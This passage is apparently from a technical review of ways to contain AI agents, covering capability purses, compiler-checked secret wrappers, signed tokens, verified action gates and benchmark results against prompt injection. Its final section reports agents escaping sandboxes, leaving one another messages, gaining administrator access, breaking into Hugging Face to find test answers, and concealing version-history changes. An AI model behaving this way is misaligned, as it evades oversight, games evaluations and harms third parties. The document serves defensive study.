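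A forwarder covers a single object. If Carol answers a message by returning a reference to a fourth object, Bob receives that reference directly and keeps it after Alice throws the switch. A membrane prevents this by wrapping every reference that crosses it, in either direction, in a forwarder controlled by the same switch. Alice can then cut off everything Bob obtained through Carol in one operation, even if she never knew some of it existed.

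### The payment limit as a purse

A checker that keeps a running total can hold the maintenance agent to 5,000 euros a day. But if the agent hands part of the work to a sub-agent, the checker needs a record of the sub-agent and a rule for sharing the limit between the two. A purse enforces the limit without that record or rule.

A purse is an object inside the payment service that holds an amount of money. It offers three operations.

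- `balance()` returns the amount left.
- `split(n)` checks that *n* is positive and no larger than the balance, subtracts *n*, and returns a new purse that contains *n*.
- `pay(supplier, n)` makes the same check, subtracts *n*, and sends *n* euros to the supplier.

Only the owner holds a reference to the mint, the object that can create a purse from nothing. Each morning the owner uses the mint to make a purse containing 5,000 euros and gives the agent a reference to that purse. The agent splits off 2,000 euros for a sub-agent that orders spare parts.

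| Event | Agent's purse | Sub-agent's purse | Paid out | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner creates the purse | 5,000 | none | 0 | 5,000 |
| Agent splits off 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Sub-agent pays 1,500 | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Sub-agent tries to pay 600 | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Agent pays 3,000 | 0 | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |

If *a* and *b* are the two balances and *s* is the amount already paid, then *a* + *b* + *s* = 5,000 at every step. A split moves money from *a* to *b*, a payment moves it from *a* or *b* to *s*, and the agents have no operation that adds money. The sum stays the same however many sub-agents there are and whatever they say to one another. The owner doesn't have to register the sub-agents or even know about them.

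The guarantee holds only if a few lines of code are correct. Without the check that *n* is positive, an agent could pay a negative amount and increase its balance. The balance check and the subtraction must happen as one step, because otherwise two simultaneous requests could both pass the check before either reduces the balance. If the bank does not respond, the purse must restore the money only after confirming that the payment failed.

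The limit is also daily, so money left over from one day must not raise the next day's limit. In the table, the sub-agent's purse still holds 500 euros at the end of the day, and with a new purse the next morning the two agents could spend 5,500. The owner can put the first purse behind a membrane and revoke all access through it at midnight. A simple forwarder would not be enough, because `split` returned the sub-agent's purse as a new reference, which the forwarder would not cover.

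`pay` can also require a reference to a supplier instead of an account number. The owner would then give the agent references to approved suppliers, and the agent could not pay an account number planted in a work order. It could still pay the wrong approved supplier.

### Boebert's objection and the EROS proof

Military users want a different guarantee, that secret information never reaches people without clearance. In 1984 Earl Boebert argued that a plain capability machine cannot provide it. His argument, as Miller and colleagues describe it, concerns two rules. A program may read only at or below its own clearance level, and it may write only at or above that level. The second rule, known as the *-property (pronounced "star property"), stops a program with high clearance from copying secrets to a place where programs with lower clearance can read them.

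Boebert imagined a program called Alice and a memory segment called Low at the lower level, and a program called Bob and a segment called High at the upper level. The rules allow Alice to write to Low, so she holds a capability to do that. She stores the capability in Low as if it were data. The rules allow Bob to read Low, so he gets the capability from there. He can now read data from High and write it to Low, where Alice can read it. This breaks the rules, even though each capability the system issued was consistent with them.

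Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only where a program can send a capability anywhere it can send data. KeyKOS, EROS, E and nearly all other capability systems separate capabilities from data. A designer can therefore issue separate capabilities for moving data and for moving capabilities, and issue none of the second kind between levels. Bob can still read the data in Low but cannot pick up a capability there. This answers the objection as Boebert stated it, with no additional access checks. His result still holds for systems that represent capabilities as bit strings indistinguishable from other data, though some of these systems include extra protections.

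Capability systems can confine a program, meaning they can prevent it from passing on what it learns, although Boebert's argument contributed to a wider belief that they cannot. KeyKOS had a mechanism for confinement in the 1980s, and EROS developed it further. Before a new program runs, an EROS component called a constructor examines the capabilities the program would start with. If none of them would let the program send information out, the user can give it confidential data. Shapiro and Weber (2000) provided a formal proof of confinement. According to Miller and colleagues, the proof covers any capability system with independent controls on the transfer of data and of capabilities, and shows that such a system can enforce both confinement and the *-property.

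The proof covers the design of EROS but not its code, whereas the later seL4 proofs also cover code. In a mailing-list post, Shapiro (2005) accepted that EROS might contain bugs. He argued that EROS, unlike the Unix standard, at least had a definition of correct behaviour that people could use to find them. Miller and Shapiro also exclude covert channels, such as timing, from their analysis.

The dispute matters for language models because everything a model handles is a string. A model that can see a capability as text can copy it into an email, a log or another agent's instructions, which makes Boebert's attack possible again. The real references therefore have to stay in a table outside the model. The model can work with labels such as "purse 1", which are useless to anyone without the table.

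### TACIT: checking an agent's code before it runs

Odersky and his group at EPFL in Lausanne apply object capabilities to AI agents in a system called TACIT. The model writes a short Scala program instead of requesting one tool at a time. A compiler checks the program before it runs and rejects it if it could use a capability in a forbidden way. The agent doesn't have to be written in Scala, because TACIT connects to it through the Model Context Protocol.

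The compiler's method is called capture checking. In an ordinary language, a type describes the form of a value, for instance "a function from text to text". Capture checking adds a list of the capabilities that the value might use. If `f` is a capability for a file, a function that writes its input to the file and then returns the input has the type `String ->{f} String`. A function of type `String -> String` has an empty list, so it is pure, meaning it can only compute a result. The compiler works out these lists itself and rejects code that uses a capability missing from them.

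TACIT places secrets in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can't open the wrapper, but it can compute on the contents through an operation called `map`, which accepts only pure functions and returns another wrapped value. For example, an agent could count the words in a wrapped bank statement. If its function also tried to write the statement to a log, the log would appear in the function's type and the compiler would reject the program. Earlier capability languages such as E check access only while a program runs, so they cannot require in advance that one part of a program has no effects.

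The agent can also print a wrapped value for the user without the agent's model seeing it. The user's terminal shows the contents, and the model receives only the word "Classified" and four asterisks. If a task requires reading the secret, such as summarising a contract, the agent can send it to a second, trusted model that runs locally, and the answer comes back wrapped. Other capabilities are temporary. When an agent opens a folder, it gets access for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to carry the access out of the block.

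Odersky and colleagues trust the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the compiled code and the local model. They don't trust the cloud model, the code it writes or anything it reads, and they assume the cloud model may be working for the attacker. The reusable part of the library has only about 1,000 lines. The compiler and the Java virtual machine, on which Scala programs usually run, are much larger than seL4, and a serious bug in either could defeat the wrapper. Capture checking is still an experimental feature of Scala. Machine-checked proofs cover its basic type system, but nobody has yet proved that TACIT's restricted version of Scala provides all the guarantees it should. Odersky and colleagues recommend running TACIT in a sandbox as a second defence, so their design complements a separation kernel.

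They tested TACIT on a small software project with a directory of secrets, including access keys and a database. They paired each of 12 ordinary user tasks with 10 planted instructions, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials the user asked for the secrets, 5 times directly and 6 times under a pretext such as an emergency password change. They ran each of two models through all 131 trials twice, once with the wrapper and once without. The task columns below cover only the 120 trials with ordinary tasks.

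| Model | No leak, with wrapper | No leak, without | Tasks done, with wrapper | Tasks done, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 of 131 | 129 of 131 | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 of 131 | 120 of 131 | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The perfect scores with the wrapper are expected from its design, and 131 trials add little to the argument from types. Without the wrapper, MiniMax revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 trials in which the user asked for them, and Sonnet in 2. Planted instructions never succeeded against Sonnet even without the wrapper, so those trials can't show whether the wrapper benefits a model of that quality. The task results are more useful, because they show that agents could work with secrets they couldn't read. Sonnet's lower score without the wrapper may be an artefact, because it often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about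 a planted instruction.

Agents performed about as well on general tests when they wrote checked programs. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to the compiler's error messages and the clearer form of the data. The compiler rejected between 0.3% and 7.9% of the programs on this benchmark, and the agents usually repaired them in one or two attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 programming problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five problems.

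The group also ran AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, with two other models, and one of 1,926 attacks succeeded. The user had asked the agent to book a particular hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation in that hotel's reviews for a different one. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, which AgentDojo counted as a success for the attacker because the quote included the other hotel's name. Odersky and colleagues correctly reply that the policy allows public reviews to reach the user. But a user who trusts the agent might still act on the planted recommendation, and no limit on the agent's own actions would prevent that.

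TACIT reduced task completion unevenly across AgentDojo. With o4-mini-high, it completed 53% of the office tasks, compared with 81% for CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks untrusted data while a program runs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL only 1%. Odersky and colleagues nonetheless call the two defences comparable.

TACIT explicitly does not aim to make the agent's answers correct, close covert channels, or follow data into external programs. An agent could use a covert channel to reveal one bit of a secret, for example by making a computation take longer when the bit is 1. Once an agent starts an outside command, only the list of permitted commands protects the user. This is a substantial gap for coding agents, which run such commands constantly.

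A follow-up, *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), lets a program call the model from any point in its code. The model answers with more code, which the compiler checks as if a person had written it at that point. The agent's only permissions are the names visible there. To limit a sub-agent to 2,000 euros, a developer could call it from a function where the only visible purse holds that amount. The developer has to set up this narrower scope deliberately, because a call nested inside the agent's own code can use everything the agent can. The compiler rejects an unsafe program as a whole, so a rejected program never stops halfway through a series of changes. With a capable model, LACUNA completed 76% of 392 τ²-bench tasks, about the same as an ordinary agent.

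### Signed tokens

Object references work best within one machine or one programming language. Agents usually call tools on other companies' servers, where a signed token is a more practical form of capability. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that uses such tokens. When an agent proposes a tool call, a policy engine decides whether to allow it and, if so, issues a signed token, which a gateway in front of the tool checks. Each token specifies one agent, one session, one action, one resource, a declared purpose, an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. In the paper's example policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

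The policy engine also checks where important values came from. If a payment's recipient appears only in material the policy marks as untrusted, the engine refuses the token. An agent loses trust when it makes suspicious requests, and under the default settings it loses access to all tools on the third one.

An agent can pass a weaker token to another agent in the same session. Let *a* be the action a token allows, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of times that holders may pass it on. A derived token, with values *a*′, *r*′ and so on, must satisfy

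*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

This rule is weaker than the purse. It limits each derived token separately, so the derived budgets can add up to more than the original. Under this rule, an agent with a budget of five calls could give five to each of two sub-agents. To protect a shared total, the gateway would have to count every call against the original token's budget. The budget is also measured in calls, but the site's owner wants a limit in euros.

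Suresh and Gao ran the 949 attacks in their version of AgentDojo. With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of successful attacks fell from 45.6% to 5.1%, and with GPT-5.4 it fell from 33.2% to zero. The policy was the same for both models, so the zero is partly due to GPT-5.4 resisting attacks that the policy let through. Suresh and Gao attribute the remaining successes against GPT-4o, on AgentDojo and a second benchmark, to three causes: some attacks targeted only the text of the agent's answer, some used an argument that the policy did not protect, and some arrived through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. On AgentDojo tasks without an attack, the system lowered the completion rate by 3 to 7 percentage points. Suresh and Gao could see the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote the policies, and they have not yet tested the system against attackers who adapt to it.

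The main difference between a token and an object reference is that a token is data, so it can travel in any message. Miller and colleagues make the same point about an older system of signed certificates, which they compare to keys that anyone can copy and hand to anyone else. An object reference can move only along another reference, so an engineer can work out from the diagram who might ever obtain it. AgentCap ties each token to one agent and session, which makes a stolen copy useless elsewhere, but the gateway then has to establish who is presenting the token. The gateway also has to compare the token with the arguments of the call, because the model still writes the recipient of a payment as ordinary text. An object reference both identifies the recipient and gives permission to pay them.

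An advantage of tokens is that a server can verify the signature without contacting the issuer. However, a token can express only the restrictions its format provides for, whereas an object can apply any rule a programmer writes. The two can work together. In the online discussion *Comparing capability systems*, Karp and Miller (2026) treat the access model and the technology that carries it as separate choices, and note that revocable forwarders are possible in any capability system. The maintenance site could keep its purses as objects inside the payment service and give an agent on another machine a token that stands for one of them. The token could be copied or replayed, but every copy would draw on the same 2,000 euros in the purse.

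## The case for a verified gate between the model and its tools

A separation kernel can guarantee that a payment request reaches the bank only through the payment service. But the kernel treats the request as just a short message, so it handles a request for 900 euros exactly like one for 90,000. Owners want to limit payments, files and recipients, which don't exist at the level of memory pages and message channels. Some researchers therefore argue that the most important code to prove correct is the gate, the program that receives each action the model requests and decides whether to carry it out.

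Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, argue for a verified gate in agent frameworks, the ordinary software that parses a model's output and calls the tools. They point out that the most serious failures, such as copying out model weights, moving money irreversibly, deleting files or tampering with monitoring, all require the agent to cross from its own software into the outside world. A check at that boundary doesn't have to predict what the model will do. They compare it to a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise.

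They also rank their method above sandboxes, arguing that operators only audit sandboxes and nobody proves them correct. That is fair for Linux containers but not for seL4, which has been proved correct.

### The model as a source of arbitrary actions

The method starts from a fixed list of action types with typed arguments. For the maintenance agent, the list might include `pay(supplier, amount)` and `read(path)`. The proof then replaces the language model with a procedure that has no body. Dafny, the programming language and verifier that Moon and Varshney use, must allow for such a procedure returning any value of the action type. So the proof must hold for every action that an obedient, deceived or hostile model could request.

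The gate answers each action with a boundary event, such as a transfer sent to the bank. If it refuses the action, the event has no outside effect. The safety policy is a transition predicate,

Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′),

which is true or false of a single step. Here *s* is the gate's state before the step, *a* is the requested action, *e* is the event and *s*′ is the state afterwards. For the daily limit, let *s* be the total paid so far today. Π holds if one of these is true:

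- *e* is a payment of the *n* euros requested in *a*, with *n* > 0, *s* + *n* ≤ 5,000 and *s*′ = *s* + *n*.
- *e* has no effect, and *s*′ = *s*.

Real code is more complicated than this, so the proof uses two descriptions of the gate. The abstract model is short and easy to reason about, and the implementation follows the program. Each has its own states, events and predicate (Π₁ for the abstract model, Π₂ for the implementation), but both accept the same actions. A relation *R* links abstract states to implementation states, and a relation *Q* links their events. In the payment service, the abstract state could be a single number and the implementation state a ledger with one row per payment. *R* would link a number to any ledger whose rows for the day add up to it.

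The implementation refines the abstract model if three conditions hold.

1. *R* links the two starting states.
2. Suppose *R* links *m* to *i*, and on action *a* the implementation can move from *i* to *i*′ and emit *e*. Then on the same action the abstract model can move from *m* to some *m*′ and emit some *d*, where *R* links *m*′ to *i*′ and *Q* links *d* to *e*.
3. For every such pair of steps, Π₁(*m*, *a*, *d*, *m*′) implies Π₂(*i*, *a*, *e*, *i*′).

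The soundness theorem applies when the abstract model satisfies Π₁ at every step for every possible sequence of actions, and the implementation refines that model. The implementation then satisfies Π₂ at every step, whatever actions the language model requests.

The proof starts with any run of the real gate and the sequence of actions the model requested. Condition 1 links the starting states of the real and abstract gates. For the first real step, condition 2 supplies a matching abstract step that leaves the two states linked, so the condition applies again to each following step. This builds an abstract run with exactly the same actions. The first assumption covers every sequence of actions, so Π₁ holds throughout the abstract run, and condition 3 transfers the result to the real gate. The proof doesn't depend on why the model chose its actions. It also covers a model that chooses at random,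 because each run still produces one particular sequence.

The theorem is easy to prove because it relies on assumptions that are hard to establish, and someone has to establish them separately for each gate. The gate must also have a defined response to every action in every state. seL4's proof of functional correctness has much the same structure, with the kernel's specification as the abstract model.

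### The daily limit, step by step

Suppose the maintenance agent requests payments of 1,800, 2,400 and 900 euros on the same day.

| Requested | Total before | Check | Event | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 ≤ 5,000 | payment of 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2,400 | 1,800 | 4,200 ≤ 5,000 | payment of 2,400 | 4,200 |
| 900 | 4,200 | 5,100 > 5,000 | no effect | 4,200 |

All three steps satisfy Π, including the refusal. A later request for 800 euros would succeed and bring the total to exactly 5,000.

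The proof for every other sequence of requests, however long, is by induction. The total starts at zero, which is within the limit. If it is within the limit before a step, it is still within the limit afterwards, because the step either leaves the total unchanged or has passed the check.

Refinement catches errors in the code. Suppose the programmer's check counts only payments the bank has confirmed, and the payment of 2,400 is still unconfirmed. The code would add 900 to 1,800 and send the third payment. The abstract model, whose total is 4,200, has no matching step, so condition 2 fails and Dafny rejects the proof.

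An omission in the policy itself goes unnoticed. If the bank charges 10 euros for each transfer, three transfers adding up to 5,000 euros take 5,030 euros out of the account. Every step still satisfies Π, because Π doesn't cover fees.

### PocketFlow and the empty condition

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines. They verified its dispatch loop for an interface with four action types. The loop moves an agent from one step of its workflow to the next. Under the policy, an agent may read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny translates the verified program into Python, which runs the agent.

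Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. This is safe for the proofs because Dafny checks them, but a model that has read the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code already does. The pipeline therefore hides the code from the step that writes the safety property. Each specification must also pass three automatic tests: it must be valid Dafny, and verification must fail both when the pipeline removes the proof's content and when it inserts a plausible modelling error.

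The pipeline ran four times on two small agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents. Every specification passed the three tests, and Dafny verified each path through the workflow in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. That is far less effort than seL4's first proof took, but PocketFlow is also a tiny fraction of seL4's size.

One result shows that any such proof can succeed without covering the limit it was meant to enforce. The document agent may open only documents on an approved list, but the template for safety properties had fields for files and tools and none for documents. When the model was not given the code, it treated opening a document as a tool call, so the condition "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" had something to check. In a comparison run, the model was given the code, in which documents are not tool calls, and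 it left the list of tool calls empty. The condition was then true only because the list was empty, and no condition covered the documents. Dafny still accepted the proof, and all three tests passed. Moon and Varshney recommend adding a test that each condition applies to something in at least one state the agent can reach.

With the same error, the maintenance site would have a gate that never records payments and a valid proof that every recorded payment is within the limit.

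The guarantee also depends on how narrow the actions are. With `pay(supplier, amount)`, a policy can check the supplier and the amount. If one of the actions is "run this shell command", the theorem can guarantee little about what the command will do. Moon and Varshney have not yet tried the method on larger frameworks, which have dozens of action types.

### Effect exclusivity and the parts that remain trusted

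The soundness theorem is about events in a formal model. It applies to the real world only if a strict form of effect exclusivity holds, meaning that every outside effect the agent can cause must pass through the gate's typed interface and appear in the formal model as a boundary event. If the maintenance agent can also reach the bank's website through a browser that is still logged in, the theorem remains true, but the agent can bypass the gate and spend without limit.

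Even with effect exclusivity, the owner has to trust several parts that the proof does not cover:

- the policy Π₂, which may not express what the owner wants;
- the relations *R* and *Q*, and the match between each modelled event and its real effect;
- the parser that turns the model's text into typed actions, and the small piece of code that passes them to the verified loop;
- Dafny's verifier and its compiler to Python.

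The Python runtime, the operating system and the hardware lie outside the theorem altogether, as do timing and simultaneous requests.

The gate needs the kernel to guarantee effect exclusivity, meaning that the agent can act only through the gate. The seL4 layout for the maintenance site provides this for payments, because the agent's compartment has no other route to the bank. On ordinary Linux, a verified gate would depend on an unverified kernel. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and went undiscovered for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026. They recommend running a verified gate inside a sandbox. The case for verifying the gate is therefore strongest once isolation is in place.

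Other projects prove different parts of a gate. *Tether* (2026) uses a language model to check the policy. The model tries to prove in Lean, a proof assistant, that the policy always preserves a given safety property, or to find a sequence of actions that violates it. For the policy in its experiments, *Tether* reports proofs of seven such properties for sequences of any length. *Agenra* runs the proved Lean functions themselves. Python forwards each call to the Lean core, which deducts any quota and uses up any approval before the tool runs. The core confirms that a reviewer's approval exists, but the reviewer's judgment has to be trusted.

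*Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a small gate with four proved properties, including that it never releases a rejected effect and that it holds any effect that needs approval until it is approved. Three of the four levels of checking apply to a model of the gate, and the fourth tests the deployed code on a limited number of the ways simultaneous operations can interleave. The work found two real defects that ordinary testing had missed, which is good evidence that the effort is worthwhile even when the proof doesn't cover the running program.

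### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) makes effect exclusivity a design requirement. Its "kernel" is an authorisation program that runs beside the agent, not an operating-system kernel. The paper requires four properties of any such program.

- **Process separation.** The program runs in its own process, and the agent cannot change its code, settings or stored data.
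- **Enforcement on the only path.** Every consequential action passes through the program before it takes effect, because the deployment offers no other route.
- **Failing closed.** If the program is unreachable, returns an error or sends an answer with an invalid signature, the action does not happen. If the program is missing at start-up, the agent does not start.
- **Signed outside evidence.** Every allowed action adds an entry to a log that outsiders can check. The operator signs the log with a key that the program does not hold, so an attacker who takes over the program cannot forge a valid record.

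Process separation and the only-path rule restate Anderson's requirements that a reference monitor be tamper-proof and always invoked. The other two properties cover cases where the monitor has crashed or an attacker controls it.

The rule that the gate must be the only path between the model and its tools excludes several commercial products. Galileo Agent Control and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit run inside the agent's own process and act only where a developer has inserted a call to them. According to Dobrin and Chmiel, Galileo's launch material describes an agent that avoided an output check by using a different tool to perform the action.

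The machine-checked part of the Unfireable Safety Kernel is small. It consists of a solver's proof about an abstract model and an exhaustive check of one function, which decides whether to let a request through when the authorisation program has been failing. That function has only twelve possible input combinations, and an ordinary test in the same code base tries them all. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the signatures, the log and policy evaluation but did not prove them. They also did not prove the only-path rule. A checklist stops the build if one of four checkpoints is missing, and a background program looks for allowed actions that skipped a checkpoint.

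Dobrin and Chmiel also tested the program against an adversary built to escape it. They attacked a replica of their company ARYA Labs' AI system, which modifies its own code. Of the adversary's 1,000 attempted modifications, the authorisation program refused all 704 that targeted the protected core and allowed the 296 harmless ones. With the emergency stop engaged, it refused another 300, including harmless ones. In a separate campaign of 6,240 authorisation requests, no attack succeeded. Dobrin and Chmiel present these counts as evidence about the kinds of attack they tried, and no outside team has yet attacked a live deployment.

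### Attempted and executed calls

A count of refusals combines what the model attempted with what the gate allowed. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, which first appeared in August 2026, reports the two separately. Its October revision withdrew the original headline results but kept this distinction. In one test, a forged record contained an instruction to delete files, and the gate required a signed token for any deletion.

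| Model | Attempted the deletion | Deletions executed without a token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The attempt rates were measured and could change with a different model or prompt wording. The zeros in the last column, like the zero Uppala reported for hidden tools, are true by construction, because the gate runs no deletion without a token. The Haiku row is not evidence about the gate, because Haiku made no attempts for it to stop.

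A guarantee that is "true by construction" holds only if the construction is correct. An earlier version of the study's gate decided whether a file was inside the permitted folder by comparing the text of its path. In the October trials, models made 34 attempts to delete through paths that appeared to be inside the folder but contained links leading outside it. The text comparison would have allowed all 34. A corrected check, which worked out the real location first, refused them all. Both checks are deterministic, and a developer could have called either one safe by construction. Errors of this kind are the best reason to prove a gate correct, although a proof would have exposed this one only if its model of the file system included such links.

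No way of building a gate guarantees that the agent will remain useful. In another of the study's tests, full enforcement cut attack success from 18.5% to zero but also blocked every legitimate privileged request that came from a user or a tool. Uppala tested each model on 140 legitimate requests, with and without the proxy that hides forbidden tools. With the proxy, success rose from 73.6% to 82.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 59.3% to 48.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The proxy never refused a permitted call from either model, so the difference came from how the models chose among a shorter list of tools.

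### PACE: the proved version and the tested version

Most gates for agents have benchmark results but no proof that their code is correct. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents theorems and benchmarks, but the theorems apply to a different version of the system than the benchmarks do.

PACE makes two checks just before a tool runs. The path check traces where the call's arguments came from and blocks any recorded route from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect. The authority check compares the call's effects with permissions derived from the user's authenticated request. The theorems cover a version of PACE in which a blocked route stays blocked and the final call has passed the authority check. They apply only to routes and effects that the tool descriptions record.

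All the experiments used a more permissive version than the one the theorems cover. It can release a call that the path check blocked if the authority check approves it, and it can release some low-impact calls that fail the authority check. In an experiment that switched the parts on and off, the share of tasks completed with the path check alone fell from 76.8% to 13.6% on AgentDojo, and from 66.7% to zero on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents must revise their plans as they work. The version the theorems cover has to keep the path check's blocks, so it would probably complete very few tasks.

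Across eight benchmarks and three models, the tested version had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. On the full benchmarks, task completion fell by at most 2.92 percentage points. However, on the subset of 1,167 cases used to compare the system's parts, completion on AgentDyn fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. Li, Wang and colleagues note that the subset has a different mix of tasks, so how much task completion an owner loses depends heavily on the work the agent does.

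With GPT-5.6-luna as the agent, 8.1% of attacks in the worst AgentDojo group still succeeded, as did 30.8% of a strengthened set from another benchmark, InjecAgent. When the attacker could adapt to the defence, none of 30 attacks succeeded, compared with 21 of 30 against an undefended agent. With so few cases, the true success rate against the defended agent could be as high as 11.4%.

### When a model writes the policy

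A gate needs a policy, and writing one for every task is slow. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) has a language model translate a company's written policy into rules once, before the agent starts work. Ordinary code then enforces the rules without calling a model. The first drafts were often unusable. For example, the model turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% for a shop.

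With the surviving rules, the share of state-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. These reductions are measured rather than proved, because they depend on how well the model translated the policy. In a banking test, the gate refused every payment to the attacker's account. It also refused to pay a legitimate bill, because the rules allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or already paid, and this payee's account number appeared only in the bill.

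*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) has a model write a new policy for each request. The model reads only the user's authenticated request and reviewed descriptions of the tools, so planted text cannot influence it. If the user asks to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, the policy permits one payment of that amount to that recipient. The policy can also require a value to come from a particular source, such as a bill the user has named. This would let the agent pay the bill that NOMOS refused. Deterministic code checks every call. When no permission covers a step, a second model reviews the step and can grant one.

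On AgentDojo, with Qwen3-max as the agent, ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2% to zero and lowered task completion by 2 percentage points when there was no attack. Models write the policy and can extend it, so this zero is only a measured result, unlike the zeros for deletions without a token. On AgentLAB, where each attack unfolds over many steps, attack success fell from 76.3% to 29.4% against Qwen3-max and from 82.1% to 38.3% against Llama 3.3 70B. An attacker could make a harmful action look like a necessary part of the task by spreading instructions over several records, and the reviewing model sometimes granted permissions that were too broad.

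Measured attack success rates also vary between laboratories. Li, Cao and Xiao found that no AgentDojo attack succeeded against CaMeL, the earlier defence that tracks untrusted data, with any of their four models. Li, Wang and colleagues recorded success rates of 28.1% and 36.1% against CaMeL with two of their models. The groups used different models, and one averaged over six kinds of attack while the other reported the worst kind. Their results could therefore both be correct, but a ranking of gates that combined them would mean little.

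ToolFence's results show how detailed a policy needs to be. In a test based on AgentDojo's banking tasks, a policy that listed only the permitted tools accepted 89% of unauthorised calls. Adding rules about the source of each value, the stage of the task and the number of uses reduced this to 6%, or five calls. All five came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The gate applied its rules correctly and allowed the payments.

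## The case that such limits will not hold

A gate can apply its policy correctly and still send money to an attacker, as ToolFence's did. Sceptics expect most limits on agents to fail eventually, for three reasons. Capable models will find flaws in the enforcing software faster than people can fix them. The authority an agent needs to do useful work can also be used to do harm. Finally, programs and people outside the limits act on the code, files and messages the agent writes.

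### Flaws found faster than people fix them

An attacker needs one working flaw, while a defender has to remove them all. That has always been true, but a laboratory can now run thousands of agents at once. If each run has an independent chance *p* of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past a limit on each run, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 independent runs is about 63%. Agents that can share their discoveries are more likely to succeed, because all of them can reuse a method that worked for one.

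Several barriers meant to contain AI agents failed in 2026. *When the Agent Is the Adversary* (2026) analyses a frontier model that, according to an April disclosure, escaped its sandbox, took unauthorised actions and concealed its changes to a project's version history. In August the security firm Trail of Bits reported that agents using GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, had repeatedly escaped from ordinary virtual machines. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) endorses the firm's conclusion that such machines cannot contain a model with strong hacking skills. The programmer Simon Willison describes a March case in which planted text led Snowflake's Cortex coding agent to run malicious code outside its sandbox.

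### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026 with a longer technical report. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes that were meant to have no internet access, but they were allowed to install software packages through a shared service inside OpenAI's network. That service had its own internet connection for downloading the packages, and the agents got out through it. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

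| Date in 2026 | Agents' activity | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training runs, agents leave one another messages in the package service and reach the internet through it | An internal team notices, but leaders handling the July outage do not know about the messages |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
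| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents makes the service fail | OpenAI takes it offline, revokes credentials and blocks the flaws it has found |
| 7–8 July | Evaluations resume, and agents reach the internet again the next day | OpenAI does not connect the activity with an intrusion until 20 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion on 16 July |
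| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert starts the investigation that links OpenAI to the intrusion |

An unreleased research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

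The timing of the July escapes supports the sceptics. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents escaped again a day after the evaluations resumed, through a previously unknown flaw. On 19 July they used an already public flaw in the Linux kernel, so people had not kept up even with known flaws.

The missed warnings are a separate failure. Staff saw part of the activity in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and each time the work continued or soon resumed. Stopping the evaluation for good on 27 June would probably have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face, however weak the sandbox was. OpenAI had not monitored the models' written reasoning during these evaluations. It estimates that its current software for doing so would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but this is probably generous because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods with knowledge of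 the incident.

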